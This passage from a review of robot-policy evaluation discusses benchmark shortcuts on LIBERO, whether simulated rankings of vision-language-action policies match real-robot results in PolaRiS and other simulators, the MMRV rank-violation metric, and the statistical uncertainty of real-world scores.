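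Required baselines would help readers most on benchmarks with a known shortcut. If LIBERO's results tables had to include a policy without language input, a new score of 98% would appear next to that probe's 97.6%, and few people would take the new score as evidence that a policy understands instructions. A low baseline score would be less informative, because a stronger baseline might still score higher by using a shortcut.

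Jiang and colleagues also want each benchmark's official rules to state how large a gain must be to count as an improvement. This would stop the weakest claims, but a single fixed threshold would be too strict for some pairs of policies and too lax for others.

### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

The most direct check of a simulated ranking is to run the same policies on a real robot. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) did this for four VLAs in six real environments. After fine-tuning, nearly all scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to very good. Each LIBERO score came from 4,500 episodes, so noise is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The differences LIBERO measured had little to do with real performance.

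*PolaRiS* reports much better results for its own simulator, which turns a short video of a real room into a simulated copy. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and the lowest in any environment was 0.81. With four policies, a correlation of at least 0.9 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the agreement across six environments is more convincing than the result from any one of them. PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with *RoboArena* (2025), in which evaluators at different institutions compare pairs of policies on real robots.

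A high correlation can still hide a wrong order, so Jain and colleagues also report the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| × 1[the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order]

*R* is a policy's real score and *N* is the number of policies. Suppose three policies really score 80%, 60% and 30%, and the simulator ranks the second above the first but still places the third last. The violations are then 20, 20 and 0 points, with a mean of 13.3. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real scores would raise the mean only slightly.

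The PolaRiS result depends on first training every policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, to adapt it to simulated images. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies accurately, and too much of this training also lowered the correlation. Jain and colleagues also write that SimplerEnv, despite its reputation for matching real results, does not correlate strongly with them for recent general-purpose policies. SimplerEnv cannot test policies that use a wrist camera, because its background is a flat photograph.

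Other recent simulator papers report similar agreement on small samples. In *DREAM* (2026), reconstructed scenes ranked three types of policy correctly on two tasks, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points too low. A simulator can therefore rank policies correctly and still give the wrong success rate. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, but this pools easy and hard conditions, which raises the correlation for any simulator that gets harder when reality does. X2Real's correlation of 0.84 comes from a single model, so it doesn't test whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check only one task with three policies, because recreating its scenes in the real world was too difficult.

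*RoboWorld* (2026), which covers more policies, replaces the physics engine with a network that generates the next camera image. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched the RoboArena leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more trials. Jain and colleagues had found an earlier simulator of this kind unreliable because it often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object.

The real scores are uncertain too. Jain and colleagues ran each policy 20 times per environment. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost arm, reports a 95% interval of about ±15 points for 40 real episodes and treats differences under about 25 points as unresolved.

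There may also be no single real-world ranking of policies for a simulator to predict. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated policies on real robots at more than a hundred sites, and Yang, Goh and colleagues report that its rankings agree only weakly across robot types. A simulator that ranks policies correctly for one arm may therefore rank them wrongly for another.
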